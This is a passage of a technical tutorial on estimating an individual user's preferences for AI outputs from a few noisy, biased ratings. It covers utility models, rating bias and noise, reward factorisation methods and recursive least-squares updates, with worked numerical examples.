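# Estimating a user's preferences from scarce, noisy and biased ratings of AI outputs

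## The estimation problem and its terms

Preference estimation means working out how much a person likes a system's outputs from that person's ratings of a few of them. The system shows an output, the person answers with a number (stars, a slider position, a thumb up or down), and the system fits a formula to the numbers it has so far. It uses the formula to predict how the person would value unrated outputs and to choose what to show next. Recommender systems for news and films have long relied on such methods, and researchers now use them to adapt language models to individual users. Estimation is difficult because one person rates few outputs, gives the same output different numbers on different days, and does not choose at random which outputs to rate.

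For example, an assistant may have to learn how long its answers to a particular user should be. Answer length x ranges from 0 (the assistant's shortest answer) to 1 (its longest), and the user can rate each answer from one to five stars.

### The model

The usual model of such a rating is

y = φ(x)ᵀθ + ε

Here y is the rating. φ(x), "phi of x", is a list of d numbers, the features, that represent the output in the model. θ (theta) is a list of d weights, the parameters, which the system has to estimate. The raised T means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. The sum is the utility, which is how good the output is for the user, with higher numbers better. The error, ε (epsilon), covers everything that makes the rating differ from the utility.

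For the answer-length example, let the features be 1, x and x², and suppose that the user's true weights are 3.4, 4 and −5. The utility is then

u(x) = 3.4 + 4x − 5x²

which starts at 3.4 stars for the shortest answer, peaks at 4.2 for x = 0.4 and falls to 2.4 for the longest. The curve bends, but statisticians still call the model linear, because each weight only multiplies a feature. That is enough for least squares, the method that picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared gaps between ratings and predictions. The system sees none of the three weights. It sees, say, four stars for an answer of length 0.6, where the utility is 4.0, and three stars for another answer of the same length a week later.

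A utility like this one is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Engineers often work with the negative of utility, dissatisfaction, which is then convex. In both cases, a system that adjusts the length until no small change improves the result has found the best length. A real user's utility may not fit this formula. For example, someone who is equally content with every answer that fits on a phone screen and dislikes every longer one has a utility with a step, which no values of the three weights can produce. The gap between the true utility and the best formula in the chosen family is called misspecification, and collecting more ratings does not close it.

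### Where the problem comes from

Engineers posed the problem in roughly this form between 2019 and 2021, for systems such as car platoons, building heating and vehicle charging. In *Personalized Optimization with User's Feedback*, Simonetto, Dall'Anese and colleagues (2019) split the objective into a known engineering term, such as the fuel a platoon saves when its cars drive close together, and an unknown function for the comfort of the person in the car. The usual practice was to use an average user's function for the second part. They objected that human studies are slow and expensive, so the data behind such averages are "scarce, biased", and that an average may not fit some individuals at all. Their system instead learned each person's function while it ran, from noisy numerical feedback that did not have to arrive at every step. They did not fix a formula for that function in advance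 or assume it was concave.

Notarnicola, Simonetto and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Personalized Gradient Tracking with Convex Parametric Models*, used a fixed formula for dissatisfaction, a convex quadratic, and updated its weights by recursive least squares after each rating. They did so partly because a formula with a fixed number of weights can be learned faster from scarce data. Ospina, Simonetto and Dall'Anese (2021), in *Time-Varying Optimization of Networked Systems with Human Preferences*, returned to a function without a set formula but kept it convex, again to handle sparse, irregular feedback.

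In this work, "scarce" and "biased" describe the population studies behind average-user models. The engineers trusted individual users' ratings more. Notarnicola and colleagues assumed that rating errors average to zero, and Ospina and colleagues assumed that users report their preferences truthfully. These assumptions exclude much of what goes wrong with ratings of AI outputs.

An older line of work comes from bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one option and observes only that option's payoff. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, chose news articles for visitors to Yahoo's front page. They scored a click as 1 and no click as 0, and modelled the expected payoff as a weighted sum of features, the same form as φ(x)ᵀθ. On a record of over 33 million events, their algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than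 a bandit algorithm that ignored the features. In its simplest version, each article had its own θ, estimated from the clicks of many visitors. A θ that belongs to a single person can't be estimated from many people's clicks in this way.

### Ratings, and how few of them there are

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a map from one output to one number in a fixed set, such as −1 and 1, or the whole numbers from 1 to 10. A thumb up or down is the coarsest scale. If the user in the example gives a thumb up to anything worth more than 3.5 stars, then lengths 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with utilities of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.0, all count as good. The ratings then show the peak at 0.4 only because answers of that length get a thumb down by chance less often. Sliders are the finest scale. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of people's judgements of language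 models, participants dragged a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 that they did not see.

In a pairwise comparison, the user instead says which of two outputs is better. The answer depends on the difference between two utilities, so the constant 3.4 in the example cancels out. The system can learn that the user prefers length 0.4 to length 0.8 without learning whether the user thinks either is good. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rating takes one click and uses an absolute scale, while a comparison requires the user to consider two items at once but suffers less from inflated scores.

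Most users won't click even once to rate an output. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined the logs of 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs rating on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which is about one rating for every two developers. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. This was one tool at one company, and other products may do better, but the rate would have to be far higher for a typical user to give even a dozen ratings in two months. Research participants give more because rating is their task. The 1,500 people in PRISM gave 68,371 ratings, about 46 each. Users can also stop rating because they are satisfied. Notarnicola and colleagues imagine a user who is content with whatever the system decides and stops responding after the first few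 rounds.

So the formula can have only a few weights. If the errors are independent and have the same typical size σ, least squares with d weights and t ratings predicts the utilities of the rated outputs with an average variance of σ²d/t. With twelve ratings and a σ of 0.9 stars, the typical prediction error is 0.45 stars for three weights and 0.82 for ten. In the example, only 1.8 stars separate the best length from the worst, so the ten-weight formula would be close to useless, even if it could closely match the user's real taste. However, using only three weights increases the risk of misspecification.

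One way to ease that trade-off is to learn most of the formula from other people's data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) models each user's utility as a personal weighted sum of scoring functions that all users share, an approach known as reward factorisation. The shared functions were first learned from a dataset of many people's choices. After that, 10 to 20 pairwise choices from a new user were enough to estimate the weights, whereas a separate model for each user typically takes thousands of data points. The method helps only if the shared functions suit the new user.

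### Three kinds of error

With so few ratings it matters a great deal what kind of error they contain. Split the error ε into a part b(x) that depends on the output and comes back every time, and a remainder e that averages to zero over repetitions. Let r = 1 mark an answer that the user chose to rate. The ratings that the system receives for length x then have the average

u(x) + b(x) + E[e | x, r = 1]

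where the last term is the average of e among answers of that length that got a rating.

The remainder e is noise. In the example, a single rating is typically off by 0.9 stars. The mean of nine ratings of the same length is typically off by 0.3, because the typical error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. Noise in human ratings is large. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35% gave constant ratings, while about half used two different values and 15% three or more. For AI answers, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. When the first preference had been slight, they chose the same response in 17 of 29 cases, not much better than chance.

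In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the PRISM participants returned to talk to four models side by side. When they rated the models on a slider and ranked them in the same sitting, the two answers agreed on the best model in 68.8% of trials. That is a better result than the 68% above, since guessing among four models would succeed only a quarter of the time. The disagreements combine noise with any difference between what a slider and a ranking measure.

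The recurring part, b(x), is systematic error. Suppose long answers look thorough, and the user adds up to one star for that, so that b(x) = x. The ratings now follow 3.4 + 5x − 5x², which peaks at 0.5 instead of 0.4. More ratings would only narrow the estimate around 0.5. A similar bias may be present in PRISM-X, where Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters in a model's first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant chose it. At equal length, one more point on a ten-point scale of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) was associated with 2.25 more points on the 100-point rating slider. Determining how much of this is error requires evidence from outside the ratings, because a longer answer may simply contain more of what the person wanted, in which case the extra star belongs in u(x).

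Selection bias, the third term of the formula, can arise even when every rating is honest. Say the user reads ten answers of length 0.8 and would give them 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 stars, an average of 3.4. If the user rates only the answers that merit four or five stars, the system receives five ratings that average 4.2. The estimate is 0.8 stars too high, and length 0.8 now looks as good as the true optimum. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of thumbs ratings on Claude, Anthropic's assistant, were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. It warns that the people who click are a self-selected subset, whose interactions may differ from ordinary use. In the Google logs, by contrast, Nam and colleagues looked at what developers typed next and found about seven negative turns for every positive one. The users, tools and signals differ, so the contrast proves little about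 either product, but Nam and colleagues also explain their result by selection, since a complaint can get the developer a better answer and praise usually gets nothing.

The system also affects which outputs get rated. *An Unbiased Data Collection and Content Exploitation/Exploration Strategy for Personalization* (2016) describes a loop in which recommender systems show each user a few items picked to match a profile, then learn only from the reactions to those items. An assistant that shows only answers with lengths between 0.3 and 0.5 gets no ratings of long answers. If its formula is right and its choice of lengths is unrelated to the errors, the narrow range makes the estimate of θ imprecise but doesn't bias it. If the formula is wrong, the fit can be good within that range and badly off outside it.

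### Two goals

A system can use ratings to recover θ or to show the user good outputs, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

Recovering θ requires identifiability, which means that unlimited data of the kind collected would determine a single value of θ. If the assistant only ever shows lengths 0.2 and 0.6, both with a utility of 4.0, enough ratings will determine those two utilities exactly. But every curve of the form 4 + c(x − 0.2)(x − 0.6) passes through both points, so more ratings at those lengths cannot determine c. The true utility has c = −5, while c = 0 gives a flat line and any positive c gives a trough instead of a peak. Shenfeld and colleagues point out a related problem in reward factorisation. One can transform the shared functions and adjust the users' weights to compensate without changing any prediction, so a user's weights are meaningful only once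 the functions are fixed.

The yardstick for showing good outputs is regret, the utility lost over T rounds against the best available output x*:

R = [u(x*) − u(x₁)] + … + [u(x*) − u(x_T)]

Ten answers of length 0.8 each fall 0.8 stars short of the best answer, for a regret of 8. Dynamic regret measures the shortfall from a best output that changes over time, and Notarnicola and colleagues use it because the engineering costs in their problem keep changing. Both kinds of regret depend on the true utility, so researchers can't calculate them from the ratings. They instead prove bounds on regret or measure it in simulations where they set θ themselves.

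An assistant that happens to start at length 0.4 and stays there has no regret, but it never learns whether 0.7 would be better or worse. One that rotates through lengths 0, 0.5 and 1 can recover all three weights, but it loses almost 0.9 stars per answer while it does so. The same error can also matter more for one goal than for another. A user who adds half a star to every rating distorts the estimate of the first weight but does not change which length is best. The user who rewards the look of thoroughness shifts the apparent best length from 0.4 to 0.5, but this loses only 0.05 stars per answer because the curve is nearly flat at the top. Li and colleagues described "two competing goals", satisfying users in the long run and gathering information about what suits them. In their setting, the information was useful only for the clicks it would later bring.

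Other uses require the weights themselves. The engineers of 2019 to 2021 had to trade the user's comfort against a cost that changed from hour to hour, so knowing the peak was not enough. If longer answers start to cost the operator the equivalent of one star per unit of length, the best compromise in the example moves from 0.4 to 0.3. A system that has estimated the slope and curvature of u(x) can calculate this immediately, but one that knows only the user's favourite length would have to collect more ratings.

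## Choosing a preference model with few parameters

To estimate the slope and curvature of a user's utility, a system has to choose a formula for that utility before it receives any ratings. The possible formulas differ widely in how many weights they have.

### Candidate formulas

The simplest formula is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, which has n + 1 parameters for n features. It suits features that a user always wants more of or always wants less of, and features that are either present or absent, such as a code example. It does not suit answer length, because a straight line always puts the best length at one end of the range, 0 or 1, whatever the ratings are.

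A quadratic adds a weight for the square of each feature and one for the product of each pair. The products matter when features interact, for example when a user likes long answers only if they are informal. With n features, the model has 1 + n + n(n+1)/2 weights, which is three for length alone and ten for length, formality and number of examples. Ten features need 66 weights, 45 of them for products. The convex quadratic of Notarnicola and colleagues has this form. It curves upwards in every direction, so each user has a single best point.

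An ideal-point formula is a cheaper quadratic. It assumes that utility falls with the squared distance from the user's favourite combination of features, z:

u(x) = c − a[(x₁ − z₁)² + … + (xₙ − zₙ)²]

The answer-length utility has this form, since 3.4 + 4x − 5x² equals 4.2 − 5(x − 0.4)². With n features, multiplying out the brackets gives a constant, one linear term per feature and a single term for the sum of squares, so least squares can fit the formula with n + 2 weights. The formula needs so few because it assumes that features do not interact and that a step away from the ideal lowers utility equally for every feature. Giving each feature its own curvature raises the count to 2n + 1.

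| Formula | Weights | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + n | 4 | 11 |
| Ideal point, one curvature | n + 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Ideal point, a curvature per feature | 2n + 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Full quadratic | 1 + n + n(n+1)/2 | 10 | 66 |
| Reward factorisation with J shared functions | J + 1 | J + 1 | J + 1 |

In the last row, the number of weights depends only on how many shared scoring functions the designers choose, plus a constant for the user's general rating level.

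If the user gives thumbs instead of stars, any of these formulas can go inside a logistic curve, which turns a utility into a probability:

P(thumb up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[u(x) − c]))

Here c is the utility at which the user is equally likely to give either thumb, and k measures how consistently the user applies that standard. With c = 3.5 and k = 2, equivalent to noise of about 0.9 stars, an answer of length 0.4 gets a thumb up 80% of the time and the longest answer 10% of the time. The system knows neither c nor k, and from thumbs on many lengths it can estimate only the combined expression k[u(x) − c], which in the example is −0.2 + 8x − 10x². It can use this to find the peak at 0.4, but it cannot convert the curve back into stars, so it could not weigh the user's taste against a penalty expressed in stars. Thumbs also carry less information than stars. Even if the system knew c and k, it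 would need about two thumbs to estimate the utility of length 0.4 as precisely as one star rating does, and between three and four for the longest answer.

### How many ratings a formula needs

If the formula is right, fitting d weights to t ratings by least squares gives an average squared error of σ²d/t on the rated outputs, where σ² is the noise variance of a single rating. Each prediction is a weighted sum of all the ratings. If an output's own rating enters that sum with share h, the prediction has variance σ²h, and the t shares always add up to d. In the simplest case, the formula is a constant, so every prediction is the mean rating and each of the t shares is 1/t, for a total of 1. At the other extreme, with as many weights as ratings, the formula fits every rating exactly, so each share is 1 and each prediction is as noisy as a single rating.

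When ratings have noise of one star, a model with 5 weights fitted to 30 ratings has a typical error of √(5/30), or 0.41 stars. With 10 weights, the error is 0.58 stars. The full quadratic in ten features has 66 weights, and 30 ratings can't determine them because infinitely many settings reproduce the ratings exactly. It would need 396 ratings to reach an error of 0.41 stars, over eight times as many as the average PRISM participant gave.

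A prior makes the calculation possible again by adding a penalty for moving the weights away from a starting guess, such as the average user's weights. Exactly one setting of the weights is then best. But 30 ratings can inform at most 30 combinations of the 66 weights, and in every other direction the estimate stays at the starting guess.

The rule applies only to outputs similar to the rated ones. For example, with twelve ratings, four each at lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and noise of 0.9 stars, the three-weight quadratic predicts utility at those lengths with a typical error of 0.45 stars, but the error for the longest answer is about 20 stars.

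Misspecification adds error on top of the noise. An extra weight adds σ²/t to the average squared error, so it improves predictions only if it reduces the squared misfit by more than that. Suppose the assistant has one rating at each of the lengths 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, again with noise of 0.9 stars. A straight line misses the true curve by a typical 0.33 stars however many ratings there are, but because it has only two weights, its total error is 0.66 stars. The quadratic has no misfit and a total error of 0.70 stars. The line predicts slightly better but is still the worse choice here. On average, the fitted line falls by one star from the shortest answer to the longest, so the assistant would send the shortest answers and lose 0.8 stars on each. A formula for choosing outputs must be able to bend where the peak might be, even if that makes its predictions somewhat less accurate.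 With ten ratings at the same lengths, the quadratic also predicts better.

### Doing without a fixed formula

The alternative is to let the ratings determine the shape. Simonetto and colleagues did this with a Gaussian process, a model that treats utilities at nearby points as correlated. The designer chooses a function k(x, x′) for how strongly the utilities of two outputs go together, and a starting guess m(x), which they suggest taking from average users. After the first rating y₁, of output x₁, the estimate becomes

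m(x) + [k(x, x₁) / (1 + σ²)] · [y₁ − m(x₁)]

if the designer expects utilities to vary around the starting guess with a variance of 1. Let the average user's utility be 3.5 stars at every length, and let the correlation fade over a distance of about 0.2. The user gives five stars to an answer of length 0.4. With noise of 0.9 stars, the estimate rises to 4.3 at length 0.4 and to 4.0 at length 0.6, and hardly moves at length 1. The model also supplies a margin of error, which shrinks from 1 star to 0.67 at length 0.4 and stays near 1 for the longest answers. With more ratings, the fraction becomes a matrix calculation that weighs all of them together.

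Simonetto and colleagues chose this model because it is simple to update and handles irregular feedback and noise smoothly. It can also represent preferences with several peaks. But a rating provides little information about distant outputs, and with many features nearly all outputs are distant from the rated ones. For a common choice of k, their bound on regret over T rounds of feedback grows as √(nT(ln T)ⁿ⁺¹) for n features. At T = 30, going from one feature to ten makes the bound nearly 800 times larger, which is too loose to be useful.

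Convex regression is stricter. It fits any dissatisfaction that is convex, with no other restriction on shape. Notarnicola and colleagues cite a bound on its error of order t^(−1/n), and gave this slow rate as one reason for preferring a quadratic. Halving an error of that order takes 2ⁿ times the data, which is 1,024 times for ten features. The error of a correct formula with a fixed number of weights falls as t^(−1/2), so four times the data are enough. (The slow rate can only describe problems with several features. At n = 1 it would be faster than the rate for a quadratic, although every convex quadratic is also a convex curve.)

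They also object that flexible methods take more computation. For Gaussian processes constrained to be convex, computation grows as the cube of the number of ratings. The extra computation hardly matters with 30 ratings, so the case for a fixed formula is statistical, and it assumes that the formula is correct. The case is strong with ten features but weak with length alone, because a flexible curve for one feature needs few additional ratings.

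### Learning the formula from other users

Reward factorisation keeps the number of personal weights small by a different route, since a new user needs only one weight for each of the J shared scoring functions. The published systems learn from comparisons. They model the probability that user i prefers response a to response b as

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵢᵀ[φ(a) − φ(b)]))

where φ(a) is the list of J shared scores for response a, and wᵢ is the list of user i's weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model for comparisons.

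Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF. Its data is a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, filled in where the user has judged the pair. PReF uses this table to train a neural network for φ and estimate every user's weights at the same time. Because φ and the weights multiply each other, a search from random starting values often ends in a poor solution. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns of agreement that account for most of the table. PReF then adjusts φ and the weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. For a new user, it freezes φ and fits only the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution. It also chooses which pairs to show the user so that each answer reduces the uncertainty about the weights.

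Most of the tests used simulated people. In one, a language model played 84 users, each with two of 14 traits, such as a liking for short answers. Another language model compared responses tailored to a new user with untailored ones. It judged PReF's tailored responses better 77% of the time after 5 of the user's comparisons, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Variational preference learning (VPL), which uses a neural network to turn the user's comparisons into a personal code, reached 78%, 80% and 80%. PAL, which places each user's ideal point in a learned space, reached 56%, 59% and 61%. Fitting a separate model to each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF for the same performance. In another test, on PRISM data with simulated judgements added, using more than six shared functions improved PReF's accuracy little when each user supplied 40 comparisons.

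The one test with real people had 28 volunteers, who each compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues used the first 15 comparisons to fit the weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was tailored to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the tailored response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because the shared functions came from simulated users. But the result doesn't show how much of the preference came from personalization. Tailoring may have improved the responses in ways that nearly everyone likes, and a comparison with responses tailored to a different volunteer would have tested this.

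Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) simplified the first stage in *LoRe*. They took an existing reward model, a network trained to score responses for people in general, and kept its internal summary of each response, a list of 4,096 numbers. They learned only a table of multipliers that turns this summary into a few shared scores, and each training user's weights on those scores. For a new user, they froze the multipliers and fitted the weights.

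They also required each user's weights to be positive or zero and to add up to one. This saves a parameter and keeps the estimates stable, but it limits what the model can represent. A user who dislikes what a shared function rewards can't have a negative weight on it, so the set must contain another function that rewards the opposite. And because the total is fixed, the model can't give one user stronger preferences than another by enlarging all the weights.

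Bose and colleagues measured how often their model correctly predicted held-out comparisons, where guessing scores 50%. They simulated 1,000 new users with very diverse tastes and gave the system nine comparisons from each. It predicted 93.3% of choices correctly, against 86.4% for a single model shared by everyone. This test favours the method because each simulated user was a weighted mixture of ten reward models, the structure the method assumes. They also tested it on real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each of 20 new people. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 66.2%, or from 64.3% to 66.7% when the shared functions were trained on more data. On PRISM, with about four comparisons from each of 643 new users, it rose from 61.0% to 71.0%.

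### Keeping track of uncertainty

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce the ten-point gain from four comparisons when they reran the earlier methods alongside their own, variational reward factorisation (VRF), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table gives the accuracy for new PRISM users in both papers.

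| Method | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 61.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | – | 61.6% |

The single shared model scored about the same in both papers, so harder test data can't explain the drop. A lack of comparisons can't explain it either, since new users supplied nearly ten each in the rerun. However, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model end to end, while the original paper used summaries from a reward model already trained on human preferences. The method may depend on such summaries, or one of the two implementations may contain an error. Until someone settles this, the gain on PRISM could be anywhere from nothing to ten points. Noise in the choices themselves partly explains the low accuracies. If people repeat a choice 68% of the time, as in the small retest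 reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even a perfect model of their tastes could predict at most 80% of comparable choices.

The rerun also showed that personalising can make predictions less accurate when a method overfits scarce data. On simulated users with very diverse tastes and nine comparisons each, the single shared model predicted 90.5% of choices, while LoRe predicted 88.6% and PReF 81.1%. VRF reached 95.1%.

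VRF replaces the single estimate of a user's taste with a range. A network turns each of the user's comparisons into an estimated position in a space of tastes, with a margin of error. VRF then averages these positions, giving more weight to the precise ones. In one dimension, an estimate of 0.4 with a margin of 0.1 and another of 0.7 with a margin of 0.2 combine to 0.46, with a margin of 0.09. Each shared scoring function also has a position and a margin in this space, and functions closer to the user get more weight. Because the functions' positions reflect everyone's data, a user with one comparison still gets plausible weights. In the PRISM test, VRF's lead over PAL, the next best method, was largest for users with a single comparison, at 1.9 points.

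During training, VRF also moves a prediction towards 50% when the functions that matter to the user disagree. Say two functions have equal weight, and one scores response a 3 points above response b while the other scores it 1 point below. The average advantage for a is 1 point, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a probability of 73%. VRF lowers this to 65%, and pairs with such disagreement then have less influence on what the network learns.

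Neither quantity quite measures how well the system has estimated a user's preferences. The combined margin depends only on the margins of the individual comparisons, so two comparisons that contradict each other narrow it as much as two that agree. The disagreement between functions is zero whenever all of a user's weight falls on one function, even if that weight was estimated from a single comparison. Predictions for a user who is known to value two qualities equally stay cautious however many comparisons the user makes.

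On PRISM, VRF's predicted probabilities were more accurate than those of the single shared model. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On the Reddit summaries, the gap was smaller with sparser training data but slightly larger with more data. Lee and colleagues compared calibration only with the shared model, so these results do not show that ranges of weights are better calibrated than the single estimates of PReF or LoRe. VRF's speed is a more certain advantage. It computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while the methods that run an optimisation for each user take 83 to 114.

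### Fitting the same weights to ratings

All three systems learned from comparisons, although Lee and colleagues started with ratings. PRISM participants had scored several responses at a time on a slider, and the researchers kept only which response scored highest and which scored lowest. This meant they treated scores of 90 and 10 the same as scores of 52 and 50.

To use the ratings themselves, a system can keep the shared functions and choose the new user's weights w and a constant c to minimise

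the sum of [y − c − wᵀφ(x)]² over the user's ratings

Suppose the shared functions of answer length x are x for thoroughness and −x² for tedium. The user gives three stars to the shortest answer (x = 0), four to one of length 0.5 and two to the longest (x = 1). The first rating sets c = 3. The other two require 0.5w₁ − 0.25w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = −1, so w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 6, and the estimated best length is 5/12, or about 0.42. With three weights and three ratings, the fit is exact, and by the σ²d/t rule each predicted utility is as noisy as a single rating. More ratings improve the estimate, and the system can calculate the weights without a search.

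A rating model needs the constant as an extra parameter, but in comparisons it cancels out. Large weights in a comparison model mean that the user chooses consistently, whereas in a rating model they mean that the user's stars vary a lot with the features. A system that forces the weights to add up to one, as LoRe does, would therefore need both a constant and a free scale factor to predict stars.

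Training the shared functions on comparisons leaves the level of their scores for each prompt undetermined, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a medical question, for example, would not change any prediction. Ratings come from different prompts, so these arbitrary levels no longer cancel and would enter the regression as if they were differences in quality. One remedy is to generate several responses to each prompt and subtract their average score from the score of the rated response. The adjusted scores then describe how good a response is for its prompt. If the user tends to rate answers to some prompts higher than others, that tendency ends up in the error or needs a term of its own.

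Pal, Varshney and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Personalization*, did fit shared structure to numerical ratings, though not of AI outputs. They also dealt with users whose tastes the shared functions don't fully cover. Their model writes a user's d weights as

θ = Uw + b

where the r columns of U are patterns of weights that all users share, w contains the user's r multipliers for those patterns, and b contains personal exceptions, with at most k entries that are not zero. A user might share the common pattern for length and tone, for example, but have an unusual dislike of bullet points. Estimation goes round in a loop. The system estimates each user's exceptions and sets all but the largest to zero, then finds each user's multipliers by least squares, then refits the shared patterns to everyone's ratings. This works only if different users have different exceptions. If most users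 disliked bullet points, nothing in the data could show whether the dislike belonged in U or in b.

Pal and colleagues proved that the average squared prediction error for a new user with m ratings is of order σ²(r + k)/m, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for errors in the shared part. Estimating all the weights separately gives an error of order σ²d/m. With d = 50 features, r = 3 shared patterns and k = 2 exceptions, the user's ratings have to determine five numbers instead of 50, plus which two features are the exceptions. The proof assumes that the model's formula is correct and that the features follow a normal distribution.

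In tests on films and jokes, the model predicted held-out ratings better than separate models for each user did. On MovieLens, a film dataset, five exceptions on top of one shared pattern were enough, but the "users" were 241 demographic groups, some with thousands of ratings. The test on Jester, a collection of jokes rated from −10 to 10, is closer to the problem of a single user with scarce ratings. It had 100 individual users, 30 of whom had only ten ratings each for training, and one exception per user was enough to beat separate models.

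Many people rate the same film, so Pal and colleagues could derive each film's 50 features from those overlapping ratings. An AI assistant writes a new answer to almost every request, so the features of an answer have to come from its text.

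## Updating the estimate after each rating

Once a designer has chosen a formula and its features, the system needs a rule for changing the weights when a rating arrives. Ordinary least squares finds the best weights for a complete set of ratings. Recursive least squares computes the same weights by correcting the previous estimate after each rating.

### The update rule

After t ratings, the least-squares estimate θ̂ minimises the sum of (y − φᵀθ̂)². At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, which gives d equations for the d weights:

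Aθ̂ = b

A is the sum of φφᵀ over the rated outputs, where φφᵀ is the square table of products between every pair of features, and b is the sum of yφ. A new rating adds one more φφᵀ to A and one more yφ to b. The old weights solved the old equations, so

A_new θ̂_new = A_old θ̂_old + yφ = A_new θ̂_old + φ(y − φᵀθ̂_old)

where the last step uses A_old = A_new − φφᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of A_new shows that the new weights are the old weights plus a correction proportional to the prediction error, y − φᵀθ̂_old.

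Call the inverse of A the matrix R. A standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives the new R from the old one without another inversion, and the whole update takes three lines:

s = Rφ / (1 + φᵀRφ)

θ̂ ← θ̂ + s(y − φᵀθ̂)

R ← R − sφᵀR

The arrow means that the right-hand side, calculated with the old values, replaces the left. The list s, called the gain, has one entry per weight, which sets how far that weight moves per star of prediction error.

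R represents uncertainty, and φᵀRφ is the variance of the prediction for the rated output divided by the noise variance of one rating. If the two variances are equal, φᵀRφ is 1 and the update moves the prediction halfway to the new rating. If the prediction's variance is ten times the noise variance, the update moves the prediction 10/11 of the way, and if it is a tenth of the noise variance, 1/11 of the way.

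The update takes about d² operations regardless of how many ratings came before, and the system can discard the old ratings. With only 30 ratings, this saves little computation or memory, and keeping the ratings is safer because a designer who later finds a distortion in them needs the originals to correct it. The recursive form is useful here mainly because it shows how much each rating affects the estimate and can be adapted to preferences that change.

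### The starting matrix as a prior

At the beginning A is zero and has no inverse, so R needs an artificial starting value. Notarnicola and colleagues start with all weights at zero and R = ηI, where I is the identity matrix and η is a large number. Since A is the inverse of R, this amounts to starting the sum A at I/η, and the updates then minimise

the sum of (y − φᵀθ̂)² + (1/η)‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ holds the starting weights and ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. Statisticians call this ridge regression. The second term is the penalty that a prior adds, and a small η makes it strong.

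If the noise is normal with variance σ², the penalty represents a prior in which users' weights are normally distributed around θ₀, with variance σ²η for each weight. The logarithm of a normal density is a constant minus a scaled squared distance, so the weights that minimise the penalised sum are the most probable ones given the ratings. The matrix σ²R then describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

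This example can be calculated by hand. The user likes long answers, and we fit a straight line with features 1 and x. A line is a poor formula for choosing a length, but it keeps the matrices small. The starting values are R = 10·I and θ̂ = (0, 0). The user gives three stars to the shortest answer, then five and four stars to two answers of the maximum length.

For the first rating, φ = (1, 0), so Rφ = (10, 0), φᵀRφ = 10 and the gain is (10/11, 0). The prediction was 0 and the error is 3, so the estimate moves to (2.73, 0). The first diagonal entry of R falls from 10 to 0.91, while the entry for the slope stays at 10 because rating the shortest answer gives no information about the slope.

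For the second rating, φ = (1, 1) and Rφ = (0.91, 10). Nearly all the uncertainty is now in the slope, so the correction mostly changes the slope.

| Rating | Prediction | Error | Gain | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at x = 0 | 0 | 3 | (0.909, 0) | (2.73, 0) |
| 5 at x = 1 | 2.73 | 2.27 | (0.076, 0.840) | (2.90, 1.91) |
| 4 at x = 1 | 4.81 | −0.81 | (0.040, 0.438) | (2.87, 1.55) |

The batch solution confirms the last line. With the penalty of 1/10 on the diagonal, the equations are

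3.1θ̂₁ + 2θ̂₂ = 12

2θ̂₁ + 2.1θ̂₂ = 9

and their solution is θ̂₁ = 7.2/2.51 = 2.87 and θ̂₂ = 3.9/2.51 = 1.55. The three ratings would give the same result in any order. Without the penalty the answer would be (3, 1.5), the line through the average rating at each end.

The starting values still matter after only three ratings. Notarnicola and colleagues note that they soon stop mattering, which is true of their simulation, but it ran for a million iterations. Zero is an odd starting guess for a five-star scale, because it implies that a typical answer deserves no stars. Suppose instead that the average user gives 3.5 stars at every length and that individual users' weights typically differ from the average by one star. With noise of 0.9 stars, the matching η is 1/0.81, or 1.23. The same three ratings then give (3.53, 0.69), a slope less than half that of the first calculation. Whether the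 smaller slope is better depends on how well the designer knows the spread of weights among users. A large η avoids the need to know that spread, but it makes the estimate follow the noise in the first few ratings.

### How large the error is

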